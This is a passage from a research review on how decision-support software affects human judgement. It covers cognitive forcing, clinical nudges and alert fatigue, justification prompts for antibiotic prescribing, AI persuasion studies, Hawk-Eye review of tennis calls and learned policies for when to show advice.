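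Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several designs in one experiment. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing from lists of about ten ingredients. The analysis included 199 people. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75 per cent of the meals.

In one condition, participants worked without the AI. In two others, its suggestion and explanation appeared at once, and one of these also showed its confidence when it was unsure. The remaining three conditions used cognitive forcing:

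- Answering first: participants made a decision alone, then saw the suggestion and could revise.
- Waiting: participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- Advice on request: participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table gives the results for choosing the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
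|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but left much of it in place. When the AI was wrong, people who used a forcing design still chose the right ingredient far less often than people who had never seen the AI's advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which works best.

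Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people with forcing also used correct advice less. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the experiment the same way. The AI was right in three quarters of the meals. The table implies that people chose correctly in about 72 per cent of those meals when the advice appeared at once (0.75 × 72 + 0.25 × 8 = 56), and in about 67 per cent with forcing. Accuracy with forcing was therefore 19 percentage points higher when the AI was wrong and about 5 points lower when it was right.

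At these rates, forcing improves accuracy only if the program is wrong in more than about one case in five. If the program is wrong in one case in 20, forcing would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, and people may react differently when errors are rare. But they suggest that hospitals should be most careful about forcing where their programs are most accurate, unless missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a good suggestion.

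### Who benefits and who objects

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than designs that showed the advice immediately (2.95 versus 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 5), but they did not find the task itself more difficult. Average trust in the AI and wish to use the system were slightly lower with forcing, though these differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A hospital that chose software by staff preference might therefore pick a version that makes errors harder to catch.

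Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos also divided participants by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right choices from 8 to 29 per cent among those who enjoy thinking and from 9 to 26 per cent among the others. The groups differed more on the complete decision, which also required the best replacement. Those who enjoy thinking improved from 2 to 11 per cent, while the others went from 3 to 6 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

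Only the group that gained more rated the forcing designs significantly lower. Its average trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and its wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos worry that forcing could widen the gap between people, because those who enjoy thinking already did better at the task.

### Advice on request

Letting people decide whether to see the advice is the lightest form of forcing, since anyone who doesn't want help can carry on without it. *Addressing Cognitive Biases in Augmented Business Decision Systems* (Baudel and colleagues, 2020) tested this for business decisions. In its first experiment, people alone were right 72 per cent of the time, a recommender alone 75 per cent, and people with the recommender 76 per cent. But wrong recommendations made people's decisions 5 per cent worse. If that means percentage points, people must have gained about 7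 points when the recommender was right.

Their second experiment compared five ways of presenting the recommendations. People were better at resisting wrong recommendations when they could choose whether to see them, and one likely reason is that some people never looked.

The same habit also keeps people from using good advice. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 41 people two puzzles and three ready-made questions that they could put to ChatGPT. The replies were scripted and always correct, so anyone who read and accepted them would have solved both puzzles, but the average score was 49 per cent. Participants asked an average of only 0.63 questions, so many can't have asked any.

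### Answering first

*Thinking Twice* also tested whether people would make better use of ChatGPT's help if they first answered on their own. The two puzzles were the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant must decide whether to switch doors. A second group of 39 people could answer each puzzle alone before seeing it again with ChatGPT available. A third group of 50 had no help.

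| Group | Puzzles solved | Questions put to ChatGPT, per person |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT | 33% | – |
| ChatGPT available from the start | 49% | 0.63 |
| Own answer first, then ChatGPT | 67% (38% before ChatGPT) | 1.33 |

Hussein Keke and colleagues designed the first answer as a nudge, so participants could skip it, but almost nobody did. The design clearly increased the use of ChatGPT. The researchers think that trying a puzzle first made people notice conflicts between their intuition and other possible answers, which prompted more deliberate thought, but the experiment did not measure this directly. A simpler possible explanation is that people who answered first saw each puzzle twice, so they had a second chance to reconsider it and to notice that help was available.

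The experiment shows that answering first can improve people's use of good advice. As Hussein Keke and colleagues acknowledge, it gives no evidence about resistance to bad advice, because ChatGPT was always right. If answering first mainly makes people consult the program more, it could do harm when the program is wrong, because people in Shaw and Nave's experiments usually adopted the chatbot's wrong answers too.

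*The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice* (Joaquin, 2023), a University of Georgia thesis, seems to have reached the opposite result. It studied conservatism bias, the tendency to react too little to new information. In the formula of Rastogi and colleagues, this bias is an exponent below 1 on the evidence. In the experiment, 183 people played investors who estimated a start-up's chance of success from four ratings, such as the strength of its competitors. After 18 practice cases with feedback, those without advice still overestimated low chances and underestimated high ones. The other participants learned that their AI adviser was 80 per cent accurate, although its figures were the exact probabilities.

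| Group | Average distance from the true probability |
|---|---|
| No advice | 20.7 points |
| Own estimate first, then advice | 18.6 points |
| Advice shown with the ratings | 12.7 points |

People who answered before seeing the advice were not reliably more accurate than those who got no advice. If their first estimates were as far off as those of the group without advice, the advice reduced their error by only about a tenth. Joaquin attributes this to anchoring on their own answers. But the experiment can't distinguish overcoming conservatism bias from moving towards the program's figure without thinking, because someone who copied every figure would have had an error of zero.

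The two experiments differed in how people received the advice. In *Thinking Twice*, people had to ask for it, and attempting an answer first made them ask more often. Joaquin's participants always saw the advice, so answering first could not increase their exposure to it. The kind of advice may also matter. People who see the solution to the bat-and-ball problem can check it and confidently drop their first answer, but nobody can verify that a start-up has a 70 per cent chance of success.

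A strong attachment to one's own answer can be useful when advice is less reliable. Joaquin reviews experiments from 2015 in which Christina Rader and colleagues asked people to guess ages from photographs. When the advice was extreme, people who saw it before making an estimate ended up closer to it, and less accurate, than people who answered first. When the advice was close to what most people would have guessed anyway, those who saw it first ended up further from it than those who answered first, so answering first does not always reduce the influence of advice. Rader and colleagues suggest that people who see a figure first ask themselves whether the truth is higher or lower, and so push their estimate away from it.

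### Comparing effects and costs

The table compares the designs. Most of the evidence on how the three forcing designs perform when advice is wrong comes from one experiment, which found no significant differences between them.

| Design | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the program's choice | People accepted it more in two of the three tasks of Bansal and colleagues, but less in the largest mazes of Vasconcelos and colleagues | People usually accept it more | Reading the explanation, though a good one can shorten checking |
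| Answering first | People followed it less with the forcing designs in *To Trust or to Think* | People used it more in *Thinking Twice*, but less in the experiment by Joaquin | One unaided judgement per case |
| Waiting | As for answering first | Probably a small loss | 30 seconds per case in the experiment |
| Advice on request | As for answering first; Baudel and colleagues also found more resistance | Some people never see it | A click, and no reading time for those who decline |

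A 30-second wait per slide would add half an hour to a day with 60 slides. Asking pathologists to give their own answer before they see the advice adds little work, because they have to examine the slide anyway. It adds much more where a program is supposed to spare people most of the work, because they would have to do that work themselves first.

Researchers often ask participants to answer before seeing the advice, but they have seldom compared this with other arrangements. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded decisions both before and after the advice. Researchers need the first answer to measure reliance, but giving it is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so participants had often been through one remedy before any other could take effect. The same remedy might work differently in a hospital where the advice appears together with the slide. Among the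 experiments whose effects Raees and Papangelis could classify, appropriate reliance improved in seven, got worse in five and showed no clear change in six.

*Who Does What?* (2026), an analysis of the roles that language models play in decisions, warns that forcing can sometimes make automation bias worse. It describes tests of three designs against models' invented facts, called "read first", "highlight" and "formulate". It also mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who stop paying attention to prompts when they see too many.

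Most of these experiments lasted less than half an hour, which is too short for people to tire of a daily routine. A pathologist who has to enter a first estimate 60 times a day may start typing any plausible number just to see the program's figure. The step would then take time without producing an independent judgement, and the hospital could no longer use those first estimates to calculate the weight of advice.

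## Asking the operator to reconsider a decision

Software can also wait to prompt people until they seem to be making a mistake or forgetting something. A pathologist would then work uninterrupted for most of the day and see a prompt only when, for example, an estimate just above the 25 per cent threshold came from a slide full of inflamed tissue.

Interventions of this kind differ in how much pressure they put on the operator. Operators can ignore a reminder, but they have to dismiss an alert before they can continue, and some software makes them write down a reason. A machine can also present arguments for a different answer, or check the decision afterwards and overturn it.

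### Reminders to talk about dying

In a serious illness conversation, a doctor asks what a patient understands about their prognosis and what they want from treatment. Most people with cancer die without such a conversation on record. One reason is that oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether combining a program's mortality predictions with regular messages to clinicians would lead to more conversations.

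The trial involved 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine cancer clinics of the University of Pennsylvania's health system in 2019. The researchers sorted the clinics into eight groups, all of which started with usual care. Every four weeks, they introduced the new system in two more groups, in random order, until all the groups had it. This stepped-wedge design allows a comparison between clinics that have the system and clinics still waiting for it.

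The system had three parts:

- A program estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days from their electronic health record. Every week, clinicians could open a list of up to six patients with upcoming appointments who had the highest risks, provided the risk was at least 10 per cent.
- A weekly email told clinicians how many conversations they had held in the past four weeks and how they compared with colleagues.
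- On the morning of an appointment with a listed patient, the clinician received a reminder by text message, unless they had opted out or the patient had recently had a conversation.

Only the risk estimates came from machine learning. The emails and texts followed fixed rules, and clinicians decided whether to have the conversation.

Clinicians recorded a conversation at 3.6 per cent of appointments with high-risk patients under usual care and 15.2 per cent with the new system. The adjusted difference was 11.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.2 to 15.5). The clinicians had already been receiving weekly emails comparing them with colleagues for about a year, so comparison alone probably doesn't explain the increase. Manz and colleagues suspect that the opt-out texts may have mattered most, but the trial tested only the whole package. It can't show that the predictions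 were necessary either, because no group received the same messages about patients chosen by a simpler method, such as cancer stage.

Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the effect lasted over 40 weeks. In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, they report that the conversation rate for high-risk patients was 13.5 per cent with the system and 3.4 per cent without it. About 35 per cent of the patients whom the program had marked as high-risk died during the study, compared with 3 per cent of the others. Most of the marked patients therefore survived the study, but talking to someone about their wishes too early does little harm.

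It is less clear that the reminders changed patients' care. Among patients who died, 10.4 per cent of those under usual care had received chemotherapy or a type of immunotherapy in their last 14 days, compared with 7.5 per cent of those whose clinicians had the system. These figures imply that the odds of such late treatment were about 30 per cent lower with the system, but the paper's adjusted estimate is 75 per cent lower. That estimate is fragile because it depends so much on the statistical adjustment. It is also larger than the adjusted reductions among high-risk patients (63 per cent) and the others (16 per cent), neither of which is clearly different from zero. Hospice care, intensive care and deaths in hospital did not clearly change.

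Another trial with 4,450 patients, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (2024), tested nudges for clinicians, nudges for patients and both together. The combination did only marginally better than an active control.

### Alerts and alert fatigue

An alert interrupts people and requires a response. Hospital software produces many alerts, mostly about medicines, and clinicians override most of them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites older research in which clinicians overrode a median of 87 per cent of drug interaction warnings, with rates ranging from 49 to 96 per cent across health systems. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that override rates can exceed 90 per cent.

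When most alerts are unimportant, clinicians develop alert fatigue: they override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that matter. At one hospital described in the 2025 review, doctors saw an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check classified 92 per cent of them as clinically insignificant. Doctors therefore had to pick out about four significant alerts per admission from 44 others. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75 per cent fewer alerts.

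*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) explains alert fatigue as a shift from deliberate to fast thinking. It cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and felt less vigilant, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The number of alerts may not be the cause, since busy wards may produce both more alerts and more hurried nurses.

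Some alerts malfunction, and users are right to ignore them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists several examples. In one, a reminder to check newly admitted patients' medicines also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record.

A clinician who overrides an alert may still have considered it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 59.6 per cent of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of the 742 overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. If they did, the alert had made them reconsider. But the override button may also have been just the quickest way to close the window.

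Overrides can also reflect a judgement about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37 per cent of the alerts overall. They overrode 60 per cent when the patient had taken a drug of this kind before, but only 4 per cent otherwise. Clinicians who had stopped reading the alerts would not have made this distinction. The overrides may still have been wrong, because a patient who has tolerated a drug so far can come to harm later. The override rate was 40 per cent in both 2020 and 2024, so there was no sign that clinicians were growing tired of this rather specific alert.

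More pressure changes what people do. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports on a hospital whose software used three levels of alert for doubtful prescriptions.

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 0.99% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.91% |

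Reminders made up 42 per cent of the alerts, but only about one in a hundred stopped a prescription. The hospital had not assigned the levels at random, and it used reminders for some problems it considered minor, so part of the difference probably reflects how serious the problems were. The table also doesn't show whether the doctors were right to change a prescription. A doctor may comply with a mandatory alert without thinking again about the patient.

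The reminders in the cancer trial worked much better than these. They arrived on the morning of the appointment, concerned only a few patients a week, and prompted clinicians to do something they had been trained to do but mostly hadn't done.

### Having to give a reason

Software can also require people to explain a decision before they go ahead with it. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested this on antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. According to *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the published plan for the trial, most earlier efforts to reduce such prescribing had assumed that doctors didn't know the guidelines. More teaching may achieve little if doctors know the guidelines and prescribe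 anyway.

The trial randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one, two or all three of the following for 18 months:

- Suggested alternatives: the software listed other treatments.
- Accountable justification: the software required a written reason for the antibiotic, which became part of the patient's record.
- Peer comparison: clinicians received a monthly email. As the USC Schaeffer Center, a research institute involved in the work, describes it, the email read either "you are a top performer" or "you are not a top performer".

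*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes a pilot of the justification prompt. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections, an alert summarised the guideline and provided a box for the reason. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would state that they had given no justification. Clinicians who cancelled the order did not need to give a reason. The alert did not appear for patients whose chronic illnesses might justify the drug. The software ran automatically on fixed rules, without machine learning. It did not assess the quality of the reason, so the pressure came from the clinician's own standards and from colleagues who might read the record.

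The table gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing, as reported by MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*.

| Group | Start | After 18 months | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.0 |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18.1 |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 16.3 |

The control group's prescribing rate fell by 11 points without any of the three interventions. These clinicians had received the same teaching about the guidelines as the other groups and knew they were in a study, and prescribing may have been falling anyway. Compared with the control group, the justification prompt lowered the rate by about 7 points and peer comparison by about 5. Suggested alternatives had no statistically significant effect.

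The pilot shows how misleading this trial could have been without a control group. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell and colleagues, 2016), the antibiotic prescribing rate for the same kind of infection fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent in a year, but the fall was not significantly associated with any of the three interventions. A hospital that had introduced the prompt everywhere and compared the two years would have credited the prompt with a fall of almost 20 percentage points.

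Clinicians could avoid the prompt by entering a different diagnosis, one for which an antibiotic is acceptable. The rate of inappropriate prescribing would then fall even though patients received the same drugs. Relabelling can't explain the whole decline in the pilot, where prescribing for all respiratory infections together also fell, from 38.7 to 24.2 per cent. A hospital that uses such a prompt should count all antibiotic prescriptions, not only those that trigger the prompt.

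Medical Xpress (2017) reports that, 12 months after the interventions ended, the rate had risen from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent among clinicians who had had to justify themselves and from 4.8 to 6.3 per cent among those who had received comparisons, while the control group's rate had fallen from 14 to 12 per cent. Only the peer-comparison group's rate was still significantly lower than the control group's, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) gives the researchers' explanation that comparison may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves, whereas the justifications depended on prompts in the software. A hospital can leave the prompts switched on, as the follow-up's lead author suggested. Prescribing was still low after 18 months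 of prompts, so clinicians had not learned to click past them as they do with many drug alerts.

### How much nudges achieve on average

Results from other trials are mixed. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (2020) found that peer comparison improved doctors' behaviour in four of seven studies. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* (2026) reviewed trials in children's medicine and found more consistent benefits from accountability and feedback than from digital tools alone.

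Researchers also disagree about how well nudges work in general. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is fairly large for such inexpensive measures. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied in the same year that journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. After correcting for this, they put the average at 0.04, with an interval that reached down to zero. They also found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average effect is zero.

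Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of the problem by obtaining every trial, published or not, that two large American "nudge units" had run. These units design and test nudges for government agencies. Their nudges changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the gap to selective publication, which has more effect when studies are small.

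The two clinical trials had effects of 5 to 7 points for antibiotics and nearly 12 points for conversations with high-risk patients, well above the nudge units' average. Selection could be part of the reason, because people write about trials that succeed, and few have heard of the antibiotic pilot. But these interventions were also stronger than a typical government letter, because they reached professionals repeatedly, in some cases at the moment of decision, and colleagues could see or compare the results. Both trials were randomised and fairly large, so the effects are unlikely to be due to chance. A second hospital that copied either system would probably see a smaller effect.

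### Machines that question or argue

The prompts so far gave operators little to think about beyond a guideline or a name, but a machine could also respond to their reasoning. Pim Haselager and colleagues at Radboud University have proposed "reflection machines", which question the operator's reasons for a decision without recommending one. After a pathologist enters 60 per cent, such a machine might ask which regions of the slide support the figure, or why the pathologist has counted inflamed areas that they usually leave out. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) has a similar aim for ethical decisions, where a system would point out people's possible moral blind spots. These are mainly design proposals, and there is little evidence so far about how they affect real decisions.

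One advantage of a question is that the machine can ask it without having the right answer. A pathologist who has good reasons for an estimate can state them and keep it. But answering takes time, and people may start to give stock replies.

A devil's advocate argues against whatever someone proposes, whether or not it is right, and language models can now do this easily. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model arguing against a program's recommendation could help groups rely on the program more appropriately. However, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that, in human groups, people who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people who merely played devil's advocate. Operators may also learn to discount a machine if they know it objects to everything.

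If a machine challenges every decision, most of the decisions it challenges will usually be right. Suppose that operators choose between two answers and are right in 80 of 100 cases. If the machine's arguments persuade them to switch in 40 per cent of the cases where they are wrong, they correct 8 decisions. But if they also switch in 10 per cent of the cases where they are right, they spoil 8 others. If p is the share of decisions that were right beforehand, the arguments do more good than harm only when operators are more than p / (1 − p) times as likely to switch from a wrong answer as from a right one. This threshold is 4 in the example, and 19 for operators who are right in 95 per cent of cases.

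### Persuasive arguments and true ones

Language models can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the topics and had prepared for about eight hours, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

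The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. People were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up (correlation of 0.05).

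This is a problem for a machine that presents operators with arguments against their decisions, because those arguments need to be much more persuasive when they are right than when they are wrong. If operators respond to the number of claims, a long and confident objection could lead them to abandon a good decision almost as easily as a bad one. Operators with evidence in front of them may be harder to mislead, but these experiments did not test that.

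In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, an AI system raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. When the researchers contacted people again about four and a half months later, neither type of persuasion had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among those who replied. If arguments affected operators in the same way, a machine would have to repeat them to maintain their effect.

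In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied whether people learn from being corrected. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. They first judged four items alone, then discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

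Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points after the discussions. People changed their minds in 81 per cent of the conversations where they had been wrong and kept their answer in 99 per cent of those where they had been right. A devil's advocate needs to persuade people selectively like this, but the study can't show whether people would have resisted wrong arguments. While preparing it, the researchers removed the items that the system misjudged, so the chatbot was always supposed to support the right answer.

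On the new items, people were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Rani and colleagues suggest that the AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation. However, they describe no comparison group that did the same sessions without AI, so boredom could also explain the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. The study better supports the more modest conclusion that people did not get better at the task.

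An exploratory analysis offers weak support for asking questions instead of arguing. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions did better when they judged items before using it (a correlation of 0.46), while people whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start did worse (−0.31). Rani and colleagues examined 21 such strategies, so some correlations would appear by chance, and the chatbot may have responded differently to people who were already good at the task.

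Changing beliefs or donations differs from correcting professional decisions. There is no correct opinion on most policies and no correct donation, so the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measure how much people changed their opinions or donations, not whether the changes were improvements. The news study had right answers, but its participants were not professionals and their judgements had no consequences. A pathologist has training, a slide to check and a patient who may be harmed by a mistake. The conversations about policies also lasted a median of 14 minutes, far longer than a pathologist could spend arguing over each slide. Whether anyone should use such persuasion on operators is a separate, ethical question.

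### When a machine can overturn the decision

The strongest intervention leaves the first decision to a person but lets a machine reverse it. Professional tennis introduced this in 2006. Officials called balls in or out without help, and players could challenge a limited number of calls. After a challenge, a stadium screen showed where the ball had landed according to a camera system called Hawk-Eye, and any wrong call was publicly reversed.

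Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied how the prospect of review changed tennis officials' first calls. Tennis suits the question unusually well because Hawk-Eye, which has an average error of 3.6 millimetres, had recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. Calls from both periods can therefore be checked against nearly the same standard. The data cover 109 matches without review and 589 with it.

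Officials called more close balls in when their calls could be reviewed. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25 per cent. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. If equal numbers of balls landed on each side, the officials' overall error rate on these calls rose by about 2 points.

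The officials did not become careless overall. Among all balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, but the standard error was 0.8 points, so the difference could be chance. There is clearer evidence that they made different mistakes with review.

Almog and colleagues think officials shifted towards wrong "in" calls because of what happens after a reversal. When Hawk-Eye overturns a wrong "in" call, the point is usually settled. A wrong "out" call stops play, so after a reversal the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players may dispute that decision too. The chance of correction can't explain the shift by itself, because review corrected 33.8 per cent of wrong "in" calls and only 21.6 per cent of wrong "out" calls.

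The officials' behaviour within matches fits this explanation. After a public reversal, they tended to avoid the same kind of mistake, and they reacted more strongly if they had wrongly stopped play. The comparison between tournaments is weaker evidence, because nobody assigned review at random. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments they observed both with and without review, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. They also cite two 2026 studies of baseball umpires, who seem to adjust their decisions in a similar way now that players can challenge their calls.

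Testing a review system on past decisions will miss this reaction. Almog and colleagues calculate that if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and corrections cost nothing, the officials' response justifies spending about 32 per cent more on review than a calculation based on their old decisions would. If an uncorrected wrong "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as an uncorrected wrong "out" call, the response makes review less valuable than that calculation suggests.

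A hospital could have the same problem if its software reviewed only one kind of decision. Suppose it checked every sample that a pathologist had judged below the 25 per cent threshold. Pathologists who disliked being overruled might start to estimate doubtful samples at just above 25 per cent. The software would then overturn fewer decisions, but the laboratory would run more genetic tests on samples with too little tumour DNA and miss more mutations.

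## Learning when to intervene and with which prompt

If a hospital asks its pathologists to reconsider every slide, most of the prompts will be about estimates that were already good enough. The pathologists lose time, make some good estimates worse and may stop reading the prompts, as clinicians do with drug alerts. A program could instead learn from past decisions which cases justify an interruption and what kind of help to give in each case.

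### When a prompt is worth its cost

A prompt can lead an operator to repair a wrong decision or to spoil a right one, and it always takes some attention. It is worth showing if

q × r × G > (1 − q) × s × H + c

- q is the probability that the operator's first decision is wrong.
- r is the probability that the prompt makes the operator repair a wrong decision, and s is the probability that it makes them spoil a right one.
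- G is the value of a repair, H is the harm of a spoiled decision and c is the cost of the interruption, all in the same unit.

Suppose that a wrong decision about a sample does as much harm as wasting 100 minutes of a pathologist's time, so G and H are both 100. The software can ask a question that takes three minutes to answer, corrects half of the wrong decisions and makes a tenth of the right ones wrong. On a difficult slide, where the pathologist is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 minutes. The expected harm is 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 = 7 minutes and the interruption takes 3, so asking the question gives a net gain of 5 minutes. On an easy slide, where the pathologist is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the expected gain is 2.5 minutes and the expected harm is 9.5, so asking gives a net loss of 10 minutes after including the interruption.

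If a day's work consists of 10 difficult slides and 50 easy ones, asking about all of them loses the equivalent of 450 minutes, while asking only about the difficult ones gains 50 minutes. The question would not be worth asking on the easy slides even if it never changed a right decision to a wrong one, because it would take three minutes to gain two and a half.

The same rule also applies to choosing between prompts. Suppose the software can also highlight doubtful cells, which takes half a minute, corrects 20 per cent of wrong decisions and makes 2 per cent of right ones wrong.

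| Chance that the first decision is wrong | Net value of the highlight | Net value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.4 minutes | −10 minutes |
| 20% | +1.9 minutes | −1 minute |
| 30% | +4.1 minutes | +5 minutes |

The software should do nothing in the first row, highlight cells in the second and ask the question in the third. In practice nobody knows these probabilities, and r and s are especially hard to estimate because they depend on how a particular person will react.

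### Showing advice only where it should help

The simplest choice is whether to show a program's advice at all. One reason to withhold it is that the program and the operator rely on much of the same evidence, and another is that the operator is already closer to the truth. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, looked at data from an earlier experiment in which people estimated defendants' risk and then always saw a program's estimate. In 36 per cent of cases, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the program's, and seeing the program's estimate made about a third of those first estimates worse.

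Their alternative has four steps:

1. A participant reads a description of a defendant and estimates the chance that this person, if released, will miss court or be arrested again before trial.
2. A risk program makes its own estimate.
3. A second program, the advising policy, uses the description and both estimates to predict whether the risk program is closer to the truth than the participant.
4. If so, the participant sees the program's estimate and can revise. Otherwise the first estimate stands.

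Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 estimates that 250 people made without advice, and enlarged the data with slightly altered copies. They did not model how people respond to advice, so in terms of the rule above, the policy estimates something like q and leaves out r and s.

They then recruited 1,096 people online, who each judged 50 defendants. Some saw advice when the learned policy recommended it, and others saw it always, never or at random. Another group saw advice under an "omniscient" policy, which used the defendants' real outcomes to show it exactly when the program was closer to the outcome than the participant. Outcomes are coded as 1 for a violation and 0 for none. The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error, and the linear score is 1 minus the error.

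| Advice | Correct choices to show or withhold | Quadratic score | Linear score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | 0.560 | – |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.770 | 0.578 | 30.5% |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 | 0.578 | 68.3% |
| Learned policy | 74.1% | 0.781 | 0.622 | 73.5% |
| Omniscient policy | 100% | 0.825 | 0.653 | 72.3% |

The learned policy beat constant advice on both scores. On the quadratic score, most of the benefit came from having advice at all, since constant advice added 0.051 and choosing when to show it added another 0.011.

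Noti and Chen conclude that people with the learned policy did about as well as the risk program alone, which scored 0.801 on the quadratic measure and 0.603 on the linear one. The linear score is a poor guide, however, because it rewards exaggerated estimates. If a defendant's risk is 30 per cent, entering 0 per cent earns 0.70 on average, while entering 30 per cent earns 0.58. The quadratic score doesn't have this flaw, but it shows how hard the task was. Noti and Chen put the share of violators at 32.6 per cent, so a person who entered 30 per cent for every defendant would have scored about 0.78, the same as the group with the learned policy.

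The policy's training has a flaw similar to that of the linear score. It learned to show advice when the program was likely to be closer than the participant to the outcome, regardless of how much closer. Suppose that a defendant's risk is 30 per cent, the program predicts 30 and the participant predicts 10. Seven times in ten the defendant commits no violation and the participant is closer, so the policy learns not to show the advice. Yet moving from 10 to 30 would raise the expected quadratic score from 0.75 to 0.79, because the participant's error is large in the other three cases. If the participant predicts 60 instead, the program is closer seven times in ten and the policy shows the advice. A policy trained this way therefore tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates.

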